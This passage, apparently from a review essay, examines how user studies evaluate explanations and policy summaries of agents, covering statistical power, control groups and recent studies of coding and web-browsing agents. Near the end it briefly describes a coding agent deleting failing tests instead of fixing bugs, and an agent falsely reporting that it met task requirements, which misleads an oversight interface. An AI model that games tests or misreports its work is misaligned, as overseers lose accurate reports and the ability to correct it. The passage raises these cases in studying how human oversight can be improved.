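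People showed no significant preference among summaries of the weaker players. Amir and Amir suggest that a weak player has few skills to show, so any two summaries of it look much alike. They also suggest that its Q-values are less accurate, so HIGHLIGHTS may choose worse clips. If so, people were right not to prefer the HIGHLIGHTS summaries. The study was also small for detecting a preference. Each person rated summaries of only two players, so each player had about 27 raters in the first experiment if the researchers divided people evenly.

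Results from other tasks also fit this explanation. In Frost and colleagues' study, clips of an agent succeeding in a familiar room led many people to expect it to succeed everywhere. Solomon and colleagues' salient-contrast demonstrations had the opposite effect. They countered the assumption that feedback always helps and improved the calibration of people's trust. People may therefore judge their own understanding better when a summary includes evidence that could prove them wrong.

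### Satisfaction and preferred formats

Huber and colleagues measured satisfaction after each of their two Pacman tasks. Participants rated on a scale from 1 to 5 whether the videos gave them an idea of the agents' strategies, contained enough detail, contained irrelevant detail, and were useful for the task. The table gives p-values for the advantage of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV over random summaries.

| Task | Score | Satisfaction |
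|---|---|---|
| Identifying strategies, no saliency maps | 0.008 | 0.021 |
| Identifying strategies, with saliency maps | 0.00003 | 0.035 |
| Choosing the better agent, no saliency maps | 0.014 | 0.147 |
| Choosing the better agent, with saliency maps | 0.180 | 0.235 |

In the strategy task, participants did better with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and were also more satisfied. Among those who saw no saliency maps, average satisfaction was 3.63 with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and 3.17 without it. When participants without the maps chose between agents, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV significantly raised their accuracy but did not significantly raise their satisfaction.

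Little can be concluded from that difference. Satisfaction was also highest with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV in the choice task, and a p-value of 0.147 in groups of about 30 corresponds to an effect roughly half the size of the one on accuracy. In the strategy task, two-sided tests would raise the p-values for satisfaction to about 0.04 and 0.07, so the evidence that satisfaction matched performance is weaker than it looks. Satisfaction seems to have risen slightly with performance in both tasks.

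The saliency maps are a better example of ratings that didn't follow performance. Among people who saw random clips, the maps seemed to lower scores in the strategy task and raise them in the choice task. But satisfaction was almost the same in the strategy task (3.12 with the maps, 3.17 without) and didn't rise in the choice task. Both changes in performance could be due to chance, so this is only suggestive. Still, viewers can't easily judge whether a video contains "sufficient detail" without knowing what else the agent does.

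Confidence differed little between the groups. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV without the maps were slightly more confident about the agents' strategies and spent less time on them, even though they were the worst at justifying their answers.

Preferences were much stronger in the study of written summaries, *From Actions to Words*, where 75.5 percent of the 192 participants preferred SySLLM's text to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos. In the matching task, however, the same participants did not recognize any of the three agents significantly better with text than with video.

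The preference may still be reasonable. Participants had just watched the agent for two minutes, so they could check the text against what they had seen, and many probably liked having the pattern put into words. Real users might have only the summary. They might like it just as much without being able to tell when a fluent sentence was false, such as the one about checking for walls, which all the experts rejected.

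In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, people answered more questions about teams of robots correctly with a table of tasks and ordering rules than with side-by-side policy graphs, but their ratings showed only a limited preference for the table. The researchers suggest that people were used to flowcharts, which the graphs resemble. If so, a designer who relied on ratings might have kept the familiar format even though people learned less from it about how the robots work together.

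### The case for asking anyway

Towers and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't rely on self-reports to judge whether people can act on an explanation, and the results above support this view. Researchers can still use ratings to answer other questions. Huber and colleagues collected them partly because the researcher Tim Miller had argued that evaluations should include end users' impressions, so that explanations make sense to people outside machine learning.

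Satisfaction also matters in practice because people may ignore an explanation they dislike. Suppose one summary raises viewers' accuracy by 20 percentage points but only a quarter of users watch it, while another raises it by 10 points and three quarters watch it. Averaged across all users, the first raises accuracy by 5 points and the second by 7.5. The first would score higher in an experiment that pays people to watch both.

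Even paid participants don't always look at the explanations they are given. Huber and colleagues let people skip the videos, and some watched them for the strategy task and then stopped. People with saliency maps mentioned them in fewer than a third of their justifications in that task, and one wrote, "The green highlights didn't seem to help much." In the PolicyExplainer study, some people gave up on the text, so even an accurate description would not have helped them.

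None of these studies measured whether people would choose to use a summary outside an experiment, so it is still an assumption that people who like a summary would use it. Stated preferences are an imperfect substitute for records of which summaries people open and how long they watch them.

Confidence is worth measuring because people act on it. Two supervisors who are right equally often will perform differently if only one of them knows when to doubt their own judgment. To detect this, researchers must ask for a confidence rating with every answer, as Towers and colleagues did. An average taken at the end doesn't show whether people were sure of their right answers or their wrong ones.

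Participants' comments can also show why an explanation failed, which a low score alone wouldn't reveal. In Huber and colleagues' pilot studies for the Pacman experiment, some people thought an agent was good when the green highlighting on the maps spread over many parts of the screen, because they inferred that the agent was considering more information. In fact, the agent hadn't yet learned which parts mattered.

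## How far the experiments generalize

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* covers 238 papers on methods for explaining reinforcement learning, only 55 of which include a user study. Policy summaries have been tested with people, but many of the experiments used a few dozen people per group, three or four agents and one small game. Their results may not hold for other agents or users, and a null result may only mean that the study was too small.

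### What people can predict without a summary

People's prior knowledge of Pacman or driving can make a summary look more useful than it is. Suppose people who know Pacman correctly answer 70 percent of four-option questions about an agent without seeing it play, 75 percent after seeing a random summary, and 80 percent after seeing a selected one. The selected summary adds 10 points, but measuring that gain requires a group that sees no summary. Comparing the 80 percent score with chance, which is 25 percent, would suggest a gain of 55 points, and comparing it with the random summary's score would suggest a gain of 5.

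Gyevnar and Towers recommend a no-explanation control group in every study, partly because people can find an agent's next action easy to guess. Anderson and colleagues included one in their study of an agent that controlled a tank in a simple strategy game. In that study, 124 students predicted which object the agent would attack in 14 successive decisions. In four of the decisions, at least 75 percent of the control group answered correctly. In one of those four, nearly everyone was right because the agent had only one enemy on the map. In three other decisions, the control group was more accurate than any group given explanations.

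After each prediction, everyone saw what the agent did, so even this control group was more like one that watches the agent play than one that knows nothing about it. But accuracy didn't appear to rise over the session in any group, so people probably learned little from watching.

A no-explanation group is not hard to add. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) tested whether non-experts could recognize the causes of an agent's failures. In that experiment, 37 randomly chosen people got explanations and 33 got none.

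### Lucky and unlucky random summaries

Comparisons with random summaries depend on which clips are drawn. Suppose a third of random summaries include a revealing clip. People who see such a clip pick the better agent 80 percent of the time, and everyone else does so 50 percent of the time, so the true average is 60 percent. A study that shows everyone the same random summary will get a baseline of about 80 or about 50 percent instead of 60.

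Researchers have dealt with this in three ways:

- Amir and Amir let the random summary vary from person to person. With 40 different summaries in this example, luck in the draw would typically move the baseline by only about 2 points.
- Huber and colleagues divided ten random summaries among their participants. Luck would typically move the baseline by about 5 points.
- Huang, Held and colleagues used one random sequence of median informativeness. In this example the median summary has no revealing clip, so the baseline would be 50 percent.

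Using the median random summary as the baseline keeps one unusual draw from distorting the comparison. But when a few random summaries are very helpful and the rest are useless, the median is lower than the average, which makes the selected summary look better than it would against the average.

These precautions also apply only to the baseline, but luck can affect the selected summary too, as in the Frogger and Pacman experiments. A fairer design would also run the selection algorithm on several separate recordings of each agent and divide the resulting summaries among participants.

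### What a small study can detect

A study's statistical power is its chance of getting a significant result when there is a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent. For a standard comparison of two groups with *n* people each, the smallest difference that a study can detect with that power is roughly

*2.8 × √(2/n)*

standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how much scores vary from person to person. The table gives slightly more exact values, and converts them to percentage points for a test on which people's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points.

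| People per group | Smallest detectable difference (standard deviations) | In percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.2 | 24 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 18 |
| 33 | 0.7 | 14 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 8 |
| 175 | 0.3 | 6 |

Many groups in these studies have 10 to 40 people. A summary that raised accuracy by 10 points would be useful, but a study with 33 people per group would fail to detect that gain about half the time. If each person answered only one right-or-wrong question, the same study could reliably detect a rise from 50 percent accuracy only if accuracy reached about 82 percent. A null result from a study of this size therefore doesn't show that a summary is useless, or that two formats are equally good.

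A study with many participants can still have few in each condition. The experiments in *xSRL* (2024), on explanations of how safely an agent behaves, had 270 participants but only 30 in each of nine conditions. A study needs fewer people if everyone uses both formats. If people's scores with the two formats have a correlation of 0.5, 33 people are enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation. But what people learn with one format can carry over to the other.

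Low power also makes the significant results less trustworthy. With 20 people per group, a difference must be at least about 0.64 standard deviations to be significant. If a summary's true benefit is 0.3 standard deviations, only about 15 percent of such studies will find a significant benefit, and their estimates will all be at least twice the true benefit.

Running several tests in one study adds to the problem. A study that runs ten independent tests of effects that don't exist has a 40 percent chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.05. Dividing the threshold by ten fixes this, but then a study with 20 people per group can reliably detect only differences of about 1.2 standard deviations or more. Small studies are better off naming one main comparison in advance and treating everything else as exploratory.

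### Few agents and few questions

Recruiting more people doesn't make up for having few agents. Suppose a type of summary improves accuracy by 10 points on average, but the benefit varies between agents with a standard deviation of 15 points and between people with one of 20. The standard error of a study's estimate is then

*√(15²/agents + 20²/people)*

With three agents and 40 people, the uncertainty in the estimated benefit is 9.2 points, nearly as large as the benefit. Increasing the number of people to 4,000 would reduce the uncertainty only to 8.7 points, while keeping the 40 people and using 12 agents would reduce it to 5.4. Most published p-values account for differences between people but not between agents, so they apply only to the agents in the study.

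The choice of test questions matters in the same way. Of the 14 decisions in the tank game, a researcher who used only the four easy ones might have concluded that nobody needs explanations, while the three where the control group did best would have suggested that explanations do harm. On the three decisions with an enemy tank on the map, people who saw a breakdown of the agent's expected rewards did better than people who didn't, so using only those would have made this explanation look like a success. Anderson and colleagues point out that pooling such different situations would have made the effects cancel out.

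Towers and colleagues used a wider range of questions than most studies, with 20 game states for each of four goals. This gave 80 versions of the question for each type of explanation, and five people answered each version. But they trained only one agent per goal, and these agents sometimes made moves that didn't suit their goals, so a different agent with the same goal might have been easier or harder to recognize. Each participant answered only four questions per type of explanation. The researchers consider this too few and suggest testing three types with ten to twelve questions each.

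### Who took part and what they judged

Most participants in these experiments were paid online workers, and most of the others were students. The median participant in the study by Towers and colleagues finished in about 14 minutes, including the instructions for four kinds of explanation. A task that short has to be simple. The *xSRL* researchers chose a navigation task partly so that learning the environment wouldn't distract participants from judging the agent's safety. A simple environment makes the results easier to interpret, but it also has fewer unusual situations for a summary to leave out.

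A developer or an operator may have months to learn the task, which could make a summary more or less useful. People who know a task well can predict more without help, so a summary has less to add. But they can also more easily notice when something is missing, such as when a Frogger player never enters the river.

Some evidence suggests that participants' backgrounds matter. In an earlier Minecraft experiment by Paleja and colleagues, short status messages from an agent helped novices, while explanations made experts perform worse. Towers and colleagues tried to predict participants' accuracy from their age, gender, education and knowledge of AI and Ms. Pacman, and concluded that none was a predictor. Yet their model accounted for 22 percent of the variation in accuracy. If each of the five characteristics was entered as a single number, chance alone would account for only about 5 percent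 with 100 people, so background probably made some difference.

Gyevnar and Towers accept grid worlds and other toy environments as a first step, but want researchers to move on to settings closer to real use. They also note that the field has no standard benchmarks. Two studies of Pacman agents can differ in their agents, questions and scoring, so when their results differ, it is hard to tell whether the summaries are the reason.

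### Explanations during joint play

Working with an agent is also different from answering questions about it. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) measured how well people and an agent performed together in Overcooked-AI, a game in which two players cook and serve soup. Each of 38 people played four 80-second sessions with a trained agent. The agent gave no explanations to 14 of them, displayed short messages such as "Now I'll" followed by its next task to another 14, and spoke the same messages aloud to the other 10.

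The control group averaged 125 points and the two groups with explanations averaged 114, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.136). The reported figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval from 25 points worse with explanations to about 4 points better. The result is some evidence against a large benefit, but it does not rule out considerable harm.

Fernandes and Sardinha acknowledge that the study was underpowered to detect medium effects. They calculate that it had 80 percent power to detect differences of at least 0.86 standard deviations, but that figure matches a one-sided test. For the two-sided test they report, the difference would have to be at least about 0.97 standard deviations.

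People with explanations improved faster, by 9.3 points per session compared with 4.6 (p = 0.087), and the researchers suggest that explanations may help people adapt to the agent. But if the scores above are averages over all four sessions, these rates imply that the groups with explanations were about 18 points behind in the first session and 4 points behind in the last. They would then have been catching up after a worse start, perhaps because the messages hindered them at first or because the groups happened to differ.

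Almost all the participants were experienced gamers, who may have worked out how to coordinate without help. The agent also chose its task again at every time step, so it could announce one task and then do another, as one participant noticed. People would instead read a policy summary before playing, and it could describe stable habits, such as which side of the kitchen the agent usually works on. The experiment didn't test whether knowing those habits improves joint performance.

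### Accounts of a language-model agent's run

Several experiments from 2026 use agents and tasks much closer to real work. The agents are language models that write software or operate a web browser, and the participants often have experience with such agents. But the experiments mostly test displays that describe a single run, whereas a policy summary has to convey how the agent tends to behave.

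*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest improvement. The researchers turned a coding agent's logs into an interactive diagram of its steps. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions about what the agent had done, where it went wrong and why. Each question covered part of a different coding session, and each person saw half the sessions as diagrams and half as logs. They got 95 percent right with the diagrams and 76 percent with the logs, and took 44 seconds per question instead of 100. Whether the result generalizes depends on how closely the researchers' ten questions resemble what developers need to know.

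Two smaller studies also tested better displays. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people looked up information about two long runs, averaging 90 seconds per question with the new interface and 145 with the old one. In *Graphectory Viewer* (2026), five people investigating coding agents' runs with a graph-based viewer answered 21 of 25 questions correctly. Each set of material contained 25 runs, which is closer to what a policy summary would draw on. However, everyone used the two interfaces in the same order, and the tasks may have favored visual search.

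*XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026) reports larger gains. Twenty people examined one failed run as a raw log, another with an explanation from a chatbot of their choice, and a third with a structured report. The table shows how accurately they identified the cause of each failure.

| Participants | Raw log | Chatbot explanation | Structured report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 software developers | 42% | 68% | 89% |
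| 10 people in non-technical jobs | 18% | 52% | 76% |

Each person saw only one failure per format, and Joshi doesn't say whether the failures rotated among the formats, so easier failures could account for some of the difference. Joshi must also have given partial credit but doesn't explain how. The developers' scores with the structured report have a standard deviation of 8 points, and it would have been about 31 if each answer had been simply right or wrong. The structured report also named the cause, so a correct answer may only show that someone had read the report.

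Finding an error that the agent itself hasn't noticed is harder. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, had 12 employees of a large technology firm judge whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. Their new interface listed the requirements of the task, whether the agent had met each one, and the assumptions it had made. Overall accuracy was 77 percent with this interface and 73 percent with the agent's ordinary step-by-step record. The published averages also make it possible to work out the number of correct judgments of each kind:

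| | Ordinary record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

People caught no more errors with the new interface, although they caught errors faster, and those who missed one were more confident than before. One reason may be that the checklist was based on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a green check mark beside that requirement. A summary of many runs could have the same weakness if a language model wrote it from the agents' own reports instead of from records of what they did.

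Even a perfect account of one run is weak evidence of an agent's habits. Suppose a coding agent sometimes deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug. If it does this in half of its runs, there is a 50 percent chance that the deletion won't appear in any given run. If it does this in 5 percent of its runs, there is about a 60 percent chance that the deletion won't appear in ten runs in a row. A user who wants to know how often this happens needs a summary of many runs.

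None of these experiments asked people to predict what the agent would do on a new task. Such a test would be harder to design than one for Pacman, because a language-model agent can write almost anything at each step, so people can't choose from a full list of possible actions. Gyevnar and Towers raise the same difficulty for any agent with a very large number of actions, and suggest offering people a subset. Researchers could also ask about events that are easy to check, such as whether the agent will run the tests before it reports success, and compare the answers of people who have and haven't read a summary of its earlier runs.
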